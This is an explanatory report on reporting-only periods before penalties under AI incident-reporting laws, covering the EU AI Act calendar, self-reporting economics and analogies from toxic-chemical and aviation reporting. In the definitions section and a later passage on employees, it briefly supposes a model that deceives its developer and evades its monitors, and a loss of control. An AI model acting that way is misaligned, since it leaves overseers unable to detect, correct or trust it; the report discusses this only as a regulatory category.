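# Phased Enforcement of Mandatory AI Reporting: Reporting-Only Periods Before Penalties

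## What a reporting-only period is and how the law creates one

A reporting-only period is a time when a duty to report is legally binding but failing to meet it brings no penalty. Lawmakers use such periods when they introduce reporting duties in a field that regulators do not yet know well, such as artificial intelligence. Several laws now require AI developers to report incidents, file safety documents, or put a model through a deployment check (a test, filing or review before or at its release). Some of these laws, or the regulators who administer them, delay the date from which companies can be penalized for ignoring the duty.

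Postponing penalties helps because a regulator has to decide which events companies must report before it has seen many of them, and existing records are thin. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue built largely from volunteers' submissions, listed 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024 (figures cited in Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). Most of its top contributors come from civil society, and databases of this kind often lack the information needed to learn from failures (Wei and Heim, 2025, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*). The Federation of American Scientists considers such catalogues better suited to public accountability than to government use. Companies' own monitoring also has gaps. In one study of generative AI cloud services, people rather than automated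 monitors reported 38.3% of incidents (cited in Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*).

Nor do lawmakers agree on what an AI incident is. The European Union's AI Act uses the term "serious incident" for an event that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. California's law of 2025, known as SB 53, uses "critical safety incident" instead. That term covers:

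- theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the learned numbers that make the model work) that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model that deceives its own developer to get around monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

New York has adopted California's definition, and the FRONTIER Act, an American bill, uses the same term. These texts apply to frontier developers, companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations.

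If a deployed model deceives its developer and evades its monitors but nobody is hurt, California's definition can cover the event. Sidhu and colleagues read the European definition as resting mainly on harm that has already happened and excluding near misses.

Forms and guidance also tend to arrive after the law. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, but in November 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, was still taking comments on its reporting template and its draft explanation of the term "serious incident", according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*.

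### Three dates that are easy to confuse

For a reporting duty, "takes effect" can refer to any of three dates, though news reports about a new law often give only one.

The duty to report becomes binding on its application date, which can be long after the legislature passes the law. The regulator's enforcement powers, which are its legal authority to demand documents, inspect, order changes or impose fines, may take effect on a different date. A legislature can grant these powers in stages, so the power to impose fines may take effect later still.

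In an invented example, a parliament passes a law in January 2030 that requires companies to report incidents from July 2030. The regulator can demand documents from January 2031 and impose fines from July 2031. The reporting-only period therefore lasts a year, from July 2030 to July 2031, and the regulator can demand documents during the second half. A company that conceals a death in September 2030 breaks the law then, and the regulator can demand its records four months later. The regulator can fine the company only if the law allows a look-back, which is the power, once penalties begin, to punish failures that occurred before they began.

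### The legal forms

The simplest way to create a reporting-only period is to pass a statute whose duties take effect before the powers to enforce them. The AI Act created a reporting-only period in this strict sense for providers of what it calls general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, as large language models do. The providers' duties took effect on 2 August 2025 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*), and the Commission's enforcement powers followed a year later.

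Enforcement discretion leads to nearly the same result without changing the statute. The regulator has an enforcement power but chooses not to use it, usually announcing the choice in a notice or guideline, as South Korea's science ministry did when it deferred fines and investigations under the country's AI law. If the announcement covers a reporting duty, it also creates a reporting-only period in the strict sense. Such an announcement gives companies less security than a statute does, since a regulator can usually withdraw it more easily than a parliament can amend a law.

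The remaining forms are relatives.

A statute can delay the whole duty. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of July 2026, postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply in August 2026. The new date for systems listed in the Act's Annex III is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Until a duty applies, a company can legally file nothing, in which case the regulator learns nothing from it.

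A cure period is a fixed time after a warning in which a company can correct a breach and avoid a penalty. Texas's AI law, for instance, allows 60 days after a notice from the state's attorney general. With a cure period, the penalty exists from the first day, but only a company that ignores the warning pays it. Cure periods work poorly for reporting duties because a company can cure a missing report by filing it late, when the regulator has already lost the early notice that the duty was meant to provide.

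A readiness trigger replaces a fixed date with a condition, such as a working reporting portal, that must be met before the next phase starts. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the high-risk rules start once it had confirmed that supporting standards were available, or on a set date at the latest. The final law used only fixed dates. A trigger can end a reporting-only period or postpone a duty altogether, so it affects when a phase starts but has little bearing on what happens during it.

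Finally, a regulator can require reports before any safety standard exists. American road-safety officials have collected crash reports on automated vehicles since 2021, although no federal standard sets how safely those vehicles must drive. A company can face a penalty for failing to report, but not for violating a driving-safety standard, since there is none.

### Reasons for waiting

Supporters of such periods argue that a regulator needs reports to learn what to ask for. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. If AI incidents follow a similar pattern, a rule that covers only deaths and disasters will miss most of the useful information, and a regulator can hardly know which minor events matter until it has read some reports of them.

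Wei and Heim also explain why learning and punishment sit badly together. A reporting system can help an industry learn from failures or hold companies to account for them, but systems that do both are rare, because the prospect of a fine discourages people from reporting their own mistakes. Their suggested remedy is to run separate systems side by side. A reporting-only period does something different: it puts learning first and accountability second within a single system. The evidence for separate systems therefore carries over only in part, since a company that reports during the first phase knows that the same agency may be able to fine it in the second. (What Wei and Heim call a "phased reporting mandate" is another thing again: a quick first report that the company later completes with details.)

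The difficulty of setting thresholds is a further reason. If a regulator sets them too low, reports of little value swamp its staff. If it leaves them vague, companies can use the vagueness to avoid reporting. Wei and Heim describe how car manufacturers responded to unclear federal requirements on defect documents by denying that defects existed or that they concerned safety. One manufacturer later recalled vehicles over the problems investigators had identified. Wei and Heim also cite Kesari (2023) on American data-breach laws. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies then did not report thefts even when the thieves also took the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell 13.1% in states that closed this gap. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) argues more generally that poorly designed triggers produce systematic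 blind spots.

A trial phase could reveal such gaps before fines depend on the wording, but company reports alone will not reveal them, because unreported thefts don't appear there. Kesari's evidence came from consumers instead.

The last two reasons are time to build systems and fairness to companies, and European lawmakers relied on both when they delayed the high-risk rules. The technical standards for companies' compliance assessments were not ready, and Cooley notes that this left companies unsure how to show that they conformed. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, a news item on the political deal, reports that the delay was meant to ensure that standards and support measures were in place first. This argument is stronger for technical requirements than for incident reports, because a company may well need a standard to show that its system is accurate enough but needs much less to report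 a death to a regulator.

### Objections

Critics object that a reporting duty without a penalty does not deter companies. Kesari found that where states required companies to report cybersecurity incidents to the attorney general, consumer complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average, and Wei and Heim suggest that the duty may have deterred unsafe practices. Kesari compared having a reporting duty with having none, so the finding does not measure what fines add. It could even support the case for a reporting-only period, if exposure rather than the fear of a fine changed companies' behaviour. But during a reporting-only period, a careless company can avoid both exposure and a fine by not reporting.

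Delay can also become permanent. The Omnibus was published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026), nine days before the high-risk rules were due to apply. This late deferral made two years of preparation for August 2026 look foolish and gave companies that had waited a reason to wait again. Elsewhere, the deferral has no end date. Schwab and colleagues found six provisions in which a government had committed to building an AI incident reporting system, or to empowering a body to build one, but had left the operative step for later. Singapore's framework for generative AI, for example, recommends notification above a threshold that it does not set.

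The hardest objection to answer is that some incidents go unpunished. A developer usually sees its model's failures first and decides whether to report them, an imbalance that Gomez and colleagues (2026) call "detection asymmetry". A regulator without the power to demand documents cannot check that decision. If a company hides a serious incident that occurs during the reporting-only period, the law treats it no worse than a company that reported promptly. A look-back would fix this by allowing punishment later, but companies that expect to be punished have less reason to be frank now. A narrower look-back might avoid this problem by punishing only companies that concealed an incident.

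### How common reporting duties and penalties are

Most countries do not yet face these choices. The most detailed count comes from an August 2026 survey by Schwab and colleagues, which examined legal texts and policy documents up to 30 July 2026. It covers twenty "AI middle powers", jurisdictions that have some regulatory or market weight but host no frontier developer, so it leaves out the United States and China. The EU counts as one of the twenty, and France and Germany appear separately. The researchers chose the sample purposely rather than at random, and they warn against generalising from it.

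The count covers provisions that call for notification of a serious harm that has already occurred, so it excludes near misses. It also includes recommendations and bills that no parliament has passed. Even with these included, the total was 27 operative provisions. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions had no reporting duty of their own, including France and Germany, whose duties come from EU law.

| What follows if nobody reports | Provisions | Where |
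|---|---|---|
| No stated consequence | 19 | Various |
| Administrative fine | 3 | EU |
| Corrective order | 2 | Brazil |
| Loss of protection from liability | 1 | India |
| Penalty left out on purpose | 2 | India |

The 19 provisions without a consequence are not 19 reporting-only periods, because many of them are not binding and a reporting-only period implies that penalties will start at some point. The two Indian provisions in the last row are closer to the idea, although both are in non-binding policy documents. Guidelines for a national incident database separate reporting from any threat of penalty, and a financial-sector committee recommends a tolerant approach to encourage early disclosure.

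The survey found no binding duty in force outside the EU that requires providers of AI models or systems to report serious AI incidents. Even in the EU, a count of provisions in force may overstate how many reports companies must file today. One of the three provisions backed by fines, Article 73 of the AI Act, gives providers of high-risk systems two to fifteen days to report, depending on the harm, but the Omnibus has postponed the main rules for those systems.

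The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, published in November 2026, reviews 24 countries, now including the United States and China, using data to 31 August 2026. It rates six as having "relatively stable" arrangements for incident reporting, compared with 16 for setting technical standards. To get that rating for incident reporting, a country needed an official channel for AI incidents, a formal obligation to report, and a public record since 2024 of an authority receiving or handling a specific incident. EU law counted towards the results for France, Germany and Italy. The criteria for incident reporting did not cover penalties, so a country could be among the six without having any power to fine a company that fails to report.

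## Why a company would report before it can be fined

A company that discovers an incident during a reporting-only period has to decide whether to tell a regulator that cannot yet punish silence. Economists model such decisions by comparing costs. Suppose that reporting costs the company c, that the regulator has a chance p of finding out about an incident the company keeps quiet, and that the fine for not reporting is F. A company that looks only at money will report if

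c < p × F

The right-hand side is the expected penalty for not reporting. For example, a 10% chance of a €1 million fine counts as €100,000. During a reporting-only period, F is zero, so the expected penalty is also zero, and any report that costs something fails the test.

Companies still have other reasons to report. Some obey the law because it is the law. Others worry that if the concealment is discovered, customers may leave and a court may treat the company more harshly when victims sue. If L stands for these additional losses, the condition during the period becomes c < p × L. For example, a company that would spend €2 million on a report and sees a 10% chance of discovery would report only if it expected discovery to cost it more than €20 million (these figures, and those used to illustrate the formula below, are invented).

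The cost of reporting, c, covers much more than filling in a form. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) drew on 23 experts to work out what a report should contain when someone attacks an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision. The report would include the agent's memory, the tools it used and how much autonomy it had. The experts also warned that such reports could leak sensitive data and that attackers might target the reporting system. A report can also prompt an investigation or a lawsuit. So c tends to rise with the severity of the incident, and a company has the most to lose by reporting the events a regulator most wants to know about.

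The chance of discovery, p, depends on who else can see the incident. Witnesses and relatives usually know about a death, while perhaps a dozen employees know about a theft of model weights. Even when users notice a problem, they seldom tell the authorities. Wei and Heim cite a European Commission poll in which consumers with a faulty product reported it to the retailer or service provider 81% of the time and to a government agency only 10%. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, propose that governments accept reports from the public and from volunteers in the industry alongside the mandatory ones from companies. Their aim is fuller data, but the extra channels would also raise p, because a company could no longer be confident that the regulator wouldn't hear about an incident from someone else.

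### When the fine may come later

If the law allows a look-back, silence today can still lead to a fine after the reporting-only period ends. Let r be the probability that the regulator will be able and willing to use it. Leaving other losses aside, the company now reports if

c < r × p × F

Consider a developer with a yearly turnover of €30 billion that faces a maximum fine of 3% of turnover, the ceiling that the EU sets for providers of general-purpose AI models. F is then €900 million. With p at 10%, the expected penalty is €90 million if a look-back is certain. A report that costs €2 million is worth filing once r exceeds 2 ÷ 90, or about 2.2%. A company this large should therefore report even if it thinks a look-back very unlikely, and a regulator may achieve a good deal merely by declining to rule one out. (Whether European law permits such a look-back is a separate matter.)

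The result is sensitive to the other two numbers, as the following invented cases show. All of them keep the fine at €900 million.

| Cost of reporting | Chance of discovery | Look-back probability above which reporting pays |
|---|---|---|
| €2 million | 10% | 2.2% |
| €2 million | 1% | 22% |
| €50 million | 10% | 56% |
| €100 million | 10% | None is high enough |

In the last two rows, c might include the cost of any lawsuits that a report would trigger. A look-back works well when c is low and poorly when c is high. It raises c if it covers disclosed incidents as well as concealment, but not if it covers only concealment.

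When the maximum fine is small, however, the start of penalties hardly changes a company's calculation. Suppose the maximum is about $20,000, close to the ceiling in South Korea's AI law. With p at 10%, the expected penalty is $2,000 once fines are in force, and almost any incident report costs a company more than that in staff time alone. Under such a law, the incentive to report has to come mainly from reputation and other liability, both during the reporting-only period and after it.

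A look-back also needs evidence that survives until the regulator can ask for it. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, a period that can end before anyone recognises a slow-building attack. That requirement concerns high-risk systems, but the problem is general. If a reporting-only period lasts a year and companies may delete their logs after six months, p is much lower for an incident in the first half than for one in the second. A duty to keep records from the application date would fix this at little cost.

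### The economics of owning up

In the formula above, the fine is for failing to report. In much of the economic literature, the penalty is instead for the harmful act, and the question is how a regulator can persuade offenders to report themselves. The standard model comes from *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994). In that model, an authority examines people at random with probability p and imposes a sanction s on anyone it finds to have caused harm. A person who reports the act pays a smaller but certain sanction and avoids the examination. Offenders report if the smaller sanction is no more than p × s.

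If the full sanction is €10 million and the authority examines one offender in five, it can charge those who come forward €2 million without weakening deterrence, because offenders pay €2 million on average whether or not they report. The authority saves money because it doesn't have to examine offenders who have confessed. Risk-averse offenders also gain, because they face a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one. Innes (1999), in *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*, adds a benefit for cases where the harm can still be cleaned up. A company that reports can start cleaning up at once, whereas one that stays silent does so only if the authority catches it. For an AI model that keeps producing the same harmful output until someone repairs it, early repair could be the largest benefit.

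Kaplow and Shavell's result requires a penalty that can be reduced for offenders who report. If p or s is zero, so is p × s, and offenders will report only if reporting costs them nothing. They also show that, once self-reporting is available, the best level of examination is always above zero, however expensive each examination is. A reporting-only period with no inspections and no other liability would thus be a mistake in their model. But the authority in their model already knows which acts cause harm and how much, whereas a regulator that adopts a reporting-only period is usually trying to find that out. The model helps to estimate how many reports such a period would lose, but not how much the regulator would learn from it.

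### What American factories did

The best evidence on how companies respond to a new reporting duty comes from toxic chemical reporting. After a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the US Congress passed a law that requires manufacturers to report their releases of certain toxic chemicals each year. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures as the Toxics Release Inventory. The first reports were due by 1 July 1988.

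The journalist Cristine Russell gave an estimate of 30,000 facilities that had to meet this deadline. According to EPA (1989), 17,500 had filed by April 1989, or about 58% if the estimate is right. The rest apparently had not filed, even though this was not a reporting-only period and EPA had already proposed more than $2.5 million in penalties against companies that had failed to report.

Reporting was still poor in the second year. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, gathered data from 39 states and estimated that at least 36% of the facilities required to report for 1988 had not done so. In *EPA's Toxic Release Inventory Program*, the office's testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Peach (1991) said that at least 10,000 facilities had not reported and that some states put their non-reporting rates well above 50%. EPA's estimate was slightly lower,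 at up to one-third.

By March 1990, EPA's regional offices had identified 403 non-reporters, filed complaints against 209 and resolved 68 of the complaints. At least 10,000 facilities had failed to report, so a non-reporter had about a 4% chance of being identified and a 2% chance of facing a complaint. The agency had proposed a little over $7 million in penalties by October 1990, according to its *1988 Toxic Release Inventory National Report Available* (1990). Spread across 10,000 non-reporters, that is an expected penalty of about $700 each. This estimate is crude, because the penalties cover more than one year and companies often settle for less than the proposed amount. Still, a facility that knew the odds had little financial reason to file. A law with penalties that are rarely imposed can therefore give companies nearly the same incentives as a reporting-only period.

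Peach put much of the blame on enforcement. Several regional offices did not screen properly for non-reporters. The law also gave EPA no explicit authority to inspect facilities, so the agency had to rely on its powers under other environmental statutes. EPA had reviewed the quality of the data at only 27 of the more than 19,000 facilities that filed.

Many companies, however, may never have made the calculation. Brehm and Hamilton studied compliance with the inventory among Minnesota facilities in 1991 and found that signs of ignorance of the rule explained violations better than signs of evasion did. The violators tended to be small facilities that released small amounts. If the same was true beyond Minnesota, the third of facilities that failed to report accounted for much less than a third of the pollution, and information would have done more than fines to get them to report.

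How far this applies to AI depends on the company. The few developers that train frontier models employ lawyers who follow AI legislation closely, so one that fails to report probably knew the law. Rules for high-risk systems cover many smaller firms, some of which may not realise that their recruitment software or credit-scoring tool falls under the law. For those firms, a period of warnings without fines makes sense, provided the regulator uses it to contact them.

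Cheap reminders may help companies learn that they have to report. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Analysis of Toxics Release Inventory Data Identifies Few Noncompliant Facilities* (2017) describes how EPA changed its filing software to tell companies reporting a chemical to the inventory that they might also have to file a risk management plan. The audit also shows that comparing databases to find non-filers can produce many false leads. EPA used the risk management records to look for companies missing from the inventory between 2011 and 2015, and only 4% of the suspects were real non-filers. This figure does not measure how many facilities fail to report overall. Such cross-checks raise the chance of catching a non-filer, but each false lead takes staff time.

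The inventory also bears on whether a regulator needs a penalty-free period to learn. In the first year, sodium sulfate made up 95% of reported releases into water. In August 1988, a chemical company petitioned EPA to take it off the list. The agency concluded that it did no significant harm and proposed removing it in February 1989, about seven months after the first deadline. The company's petition contributed to the correction, along with any reports, but EPA made it quickly and while it was penalising non-reporters.

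### Why more reports can mean fewer incidents

Early totals from a reporting scheme are easy to misread. The releases and transfers that facilities reported were almost 11% lower for 1988 than for 1987, but EPA cautioned that only part of the decline came from less waste. At the ten facilities with the largest decreases, better estimates and a better understanding of the reporting requirements accounted for over 66% of the reduction.

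With incidents, the distortion is likely to run in the opposite direction when penalties begin. Suppose that AI companies have 100 incidents in the last year of a reporting-only period and report 40% of them. The regulator receives 40 reports. The next year fines apply, companies take more care and the number of incidents falls to 80, but companies now report 70% of them. The regulator receives 56 reports. Reports have risen by 40% in a year when incidents fell by 20%, and a newspaper that sees only the reports will conclude that AI has become more dangerous. (These figures too are invented.)

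A regulator can avoid the mistake only if it has an independent estimate of the share of incidents that companies report. Such estimates exist in aviation. Wei and Heim cite Dolbeer (2015), which estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the US aviation regulator's databases. Most of the reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. AI regulators have nothing comparable yet. Someone has to start collecting independent data from hospitals, insurers or users before the fines begin, because nobody can reconstruct the earlier reporting rate afterwards.

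### Who takes up an offer of leniency

EPA later tried something close to Kaplow and Shavell's deal. Its Audit Policy, introduced in 1995 and revised in 2000, reduces fines for companies that find and disclose their own violations. EPA calculates a fine in two parts, one for the gravity of the violation and one for the money that the company saved by breaking the rules. The policy cancels the gravity part if the company

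- found the violation through a systematic audit;
- disclosed it within 21 days, before the government or a private plaintiff prompted it to;
- corrected it within 60 days, took steps to prevent a repeat and cooperated with EPA.

If the company met the other conditions but found the violation another way, the reduction is 75%. In either case, the company still owes the part of the penalty that reflects its savings.

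By October 1999 about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities, and EPA presented these numbers as proof of success. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) compared about 3,400 violations that companies disclosed in 137 cases under the policy between 1994 and 1999 with violations that EPA found itself. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the self-disclosed violations but only 17% of those EPA found. The fines that EPA would have charged before any reduction were also lower in the self-disclosed cases. One telephone company, GTE, accounted for 511 violations by failing to notify authorities about batteries containing sulfuric acid at 229 sites.

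Part of the gap comes from the policy's terms, which exclude repeated violations and any that caused or might cause serious harm, so companies could not have obtained the discount for their worst cases. But emissions that did no serious harm were eligible, and companies seldom disclosed those either. This pattern fits the earlier point about c, because a company loses little by admitting to missing paperwork. An AI regulator that receives many reports during a reporting-only period should check what they contain before counting them as a success, because a hundred reports of late documentation would not make up for one unreported loss of control.

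Pfaff and Sanchirico also describe why companies may look less hard for violations in the first place. A company that audits itself creates records that a court can order it to hand over or an unhappy employee can leak, which raises p for whatever it finds. For AI developers, the equivalent would be running fewer tests on deployed models or logging less of what the models do. Fines for failing to report known incidents strengthen this temptation, and a reporting-only period eases it for a while. This may be the best economic argument for such a period, though it applies only if companies do not expect a look-back.

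Results for the companies that did come forward are more encouraging. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that firms which disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves went on to comply better and improve their environmental performance. Regulators had meanwhile shifted inspections away from these firms, and the improvement suggests they were right to. An earlier version of the study found strong evidence of these gains only at facilities with clean records, and none at facilities with a history of problems. So a regulator can learn something useful from a company's willingness to report if the company already has a good record. AI developers have hardly any compliance record yet, so a regulator cannot sort them this way at the start of a scheme.

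### Leaving penalties out for good

Some governments keep penalties out of reporting permanently. The usual model is the American Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1975 and has received more than two million reports. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send accounts of mistakes and hazards to the space agency NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes details that identify people before sharing what it has learned. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), cannot use the reports to punish anyone unless they concern accidents or criminal offences, which the system does not cover.

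Reporting can also protect pilots from penalties. NASA sends the pilot a dated receipt for each report. If the FAA learns of the same violation from another source, the pilot can show the receipt to avoid a fine or a suspended licence, although the FAA can still record the violation. Under the FAA's published conditions, the pilot must have filed the report within ten days, the violation must have been inadvertent, and the FAA must not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.

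Reporting therefore works as a kind of insurance against punishment for the mistake itself. This insurance has value only because the FAA still punishes pilots who break the rules and have no receipt. If the agency stopped, pilots would lose a strong reason to file. Kaplow and Shavell's model follows the same reasoning, and here the penalty for confessing is set at zero. People who cite aviation as proof that reporting works without penalties tend to overlook this reliance on punishment. An AI law with no fines for silence or for the underlying failures would have no such protection to offer companies in return for reporting.

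A trusted host alone does not ensure that companies take part. Wei and Heim report that the Federal Railroad Administration set up a version of the aviation system for trains, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 American railroad companies joined. Some of those left because they thought it ineffective. Voluntary reporting has also disappointed in health care, where Dixon and Frase found that it missed incidents and produced data that researchers could not compare.

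Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and health care. Compulsory systems generally cover severe harm, such as deaths and serious injuries, and companies report to a regulator. Voluntary systems cover near misses and hazards. Agencies that lack the power to punish tend to run voluntary systems, and people may trust these agencies more because they can't punish. Compulsory reporting matters a great deal for volume; by one estimate that Wei and Heim cite, device manufacturers who are legally required to report submit 90% of the reports in the US Food and Drug Administration's main database. They also write that researchers agree nobody should be punished for reporting their own near miss, since no harm occurred.

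Regulators can also have their own reasons not to want reports. Wei and Heim note that an agency may avoid asking for them if a long list of incidents would make it look bad. A reporting-only period does not remove this problem, and a new AI regulator that has promised safe technology could face strong pressure not to ask for reports.

European aviation law combines mandatory reporting with protection from punishment. Regulation 376/2014 requires pilots, maintenance engineers, air traffic controllers and other listed staff to report specified events within 72 hours. Member states must set penalties for breaches of the regulation, but they may not bring proceedings over unintentional violations they learn of only through a report. Employers may not punish staff on the basis of the reports. These protections do not cover wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk, and national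 criminal law still applies.

The European rule is close to the reverse of a reporting-only period, because it penalises silence and limits the consequences of reporting honestly. During a reporting-only period, a company faces no penalty for staying silent, but one that reports may still have to answer for the incident under product liability, data protection or criminal law. A legislature that wants frank reports from the first day could penalise concealment immediately and shield the contents of prompt reports, instead of postponing penalties for everyone.

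India's guidelines for a national AI incident database, covered in the survey by Schwab and colleagues, also omit penalties. A company faces a lower c because no phase of fines follows. But the guidelines are non-binding, so they cannot compel companies to report or protect those that do from lawsuits or other regulators. F stays at zero permanently, and the decision to report depends on L and on goodwill. The database may attract reports of minor and embarrassing failures that companies would like others to learn from, but it is much less likely to attract reports that would make a developer's share price fall.

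The comparison with aviation is also weak because aviation's protections are mostly for individuals, while AI reporting duties fall on firms. A pilot who files a report protects their licence and livelihood. In most countries, an AI developer has no licence to lose. It fears that a report will lead to lawsuits, bad publicity and help for its competitors, and a promise from the regulator cannot prevent any of these. Wei and Heim also doubt that the FAA's voluntary schemes suit AI. Developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information about their models, and harm from general-purpose AI spreads across many industries instead of one. Labour unions help run some of the FAA's programmes, but AI companies have almost no unions. In AI, cooperation as close as that between the FAA and the airlines might also lead to a regulator that serves the companies it oversees.

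Individuals still matter, because a company can report only what its staff tell it. An engineer who notices that a model has evaded its monitors must decide whether to report it internally, and fear of reprisal is one of the main reasons people in other industries keep quiet. According to research that Wei and Heim cite, this fear also weakens internal reporting when the government requires an organisation to pass reports on without anonymity. Waiving the company's fine does not protect the engineer from reprisal. Lawmakers could borrow more from aviation by protecting employees who report, whether inside the company or directly to the regulator, even if they decide that the company should face penalties from the start.

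## The European Union: a year of duties for general-purpose AI before enforcement powers

The EU's reporting-only period for providers of general-purpose AI models ran from 2 August 2025 to 2 August 2026. Several incidents became public around its end and provide some evidence of how companies behaved.

### The calendar

Under Article 113 of the AI Act, most of the Act applies from 2 August 2026. The chapters on general-purpose AI models and on penalties apply from 2 August 2025, except for Article 101, which allows the Commission to fine the providers of those models. The Commission's powers to demand documents and test models also follow the general date. Lawmakers thus created the gap by moving the duties forward a year without moving the enforcement powers. The exception for Article 101 is easy to miss, and the Future of Life Institute's *Article 101*, a page in an online edition of the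 Act, labels the fines as in force from 2 August 2025.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Penalties for prohibited practices; duties for providers of new general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers over those providers, including fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 |
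| 2 December 2027 | Main rules for high-risk systems listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Main rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products |

Because of the date in the fourth row, a company's duties depend on when it released each model. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) advises providers to work out which of their models the rules already cover. For a model released in June 2025, the duties start a year after the Commission's enforcement powers do, so older models such as this never have a reporting-only period.

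There was an earlier gap between rules and penalties for the practices that the Act bans outright, such as social scoring. The bans applied from February 2025, as Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, and the penalties followed six months later. The bans did not require anyone to file reports, so this gap was similar to a reporting-only period but not an example of one. In practice it was probably longer than six months. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives August 2026 as the start of enforcement for the bans too, and adds that enforcement depends on member states designating their authorities and giving them enough resources.

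Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to request documents from providers of general-purpose models, test the models, order corrective measures and, in serious cases, have a model withdrawn or recalled. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that publishes a guide to the Act, lists four grounds for a fine under Article 101. The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently

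- breaks the Act's rules for general-purpose models;
- ignores a request for information or gives a wrong, incomplete or misleading answer;
- fails to carry out a measure that the Commission has requested;
- refuses access to a model that the Commission wants to evaluate.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum only for companies with turnover above €500 million.

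### What providers had to report

The heaviest duties apply to providers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable models, whose failures could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American laws. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of exceeding this threshold or learning that it will, so the notification can be due before training ends.

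Article 55 requires providers of these models to track and document serious incidents and to report them, along with possible corrective measures, "without undue delay". The reports go to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models, and where appropriate to national authorities. The article does not specify a number of days. It also leaves some doubt about how serious an incident must be, partly because the Act defines serious incidents in terms of AI systems rather than models.

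The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills in these details. Independent experts drafted the voluntary code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that companies can use the Code to show compliance, but that signing it does not exempt them from the law. The Code's three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter sets deadlines for a first incident report, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved.

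| Type of harm | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The company sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and files a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The Act's own definition has no separate category for cybersecurity breaches, so a company that has not signed the Code can more easily argue that it does not have to report one.

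Signatories also promise to give the AI Office a report on each new model with systemic risk by the time they release the model. The report describes the risks they assessed, the tests they ran, their safeguards and why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. The AI Office does not have to approve the report, so a company can submit it and release the model on the same day.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Meta must still report serious incidents because the Act requires it, but it does not have to meet the Code's deadlines.

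Signing the Code has some value once penalties begin. The Commission has told signatories that it will focus on whether they follow the Code, and the European Commission's *Article 101* requires it to take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine. During the first year, when there were no fines to reduce, signatories gained mainly goodwill and more certainty about what the law required.

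### What the AI Office did during the year

The AI Office spent the year talking to companies. It received information from providers and held "technical compliance dialogues" about how they assess and reduce systemic risks, according to the European Commission's Q&A page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It also set up a taskforce in which signatories discuss how to apply the Code. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, describes the approach before August 2026 as very cooperative.

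The Commission issued guidelines for providers shortly before the duties began, but the form for incident reports came later. Benin Web TV's *l’UE reçoit un rapport sur un site allemand détourné* dates the Article 55 template to November 2025, three months after companies had to start reporting. A company with an incident in September 2025 had to decide for itself what a report should contain. The absence of penalties did some good here, because it would have been unfair to fine the company for its choice.

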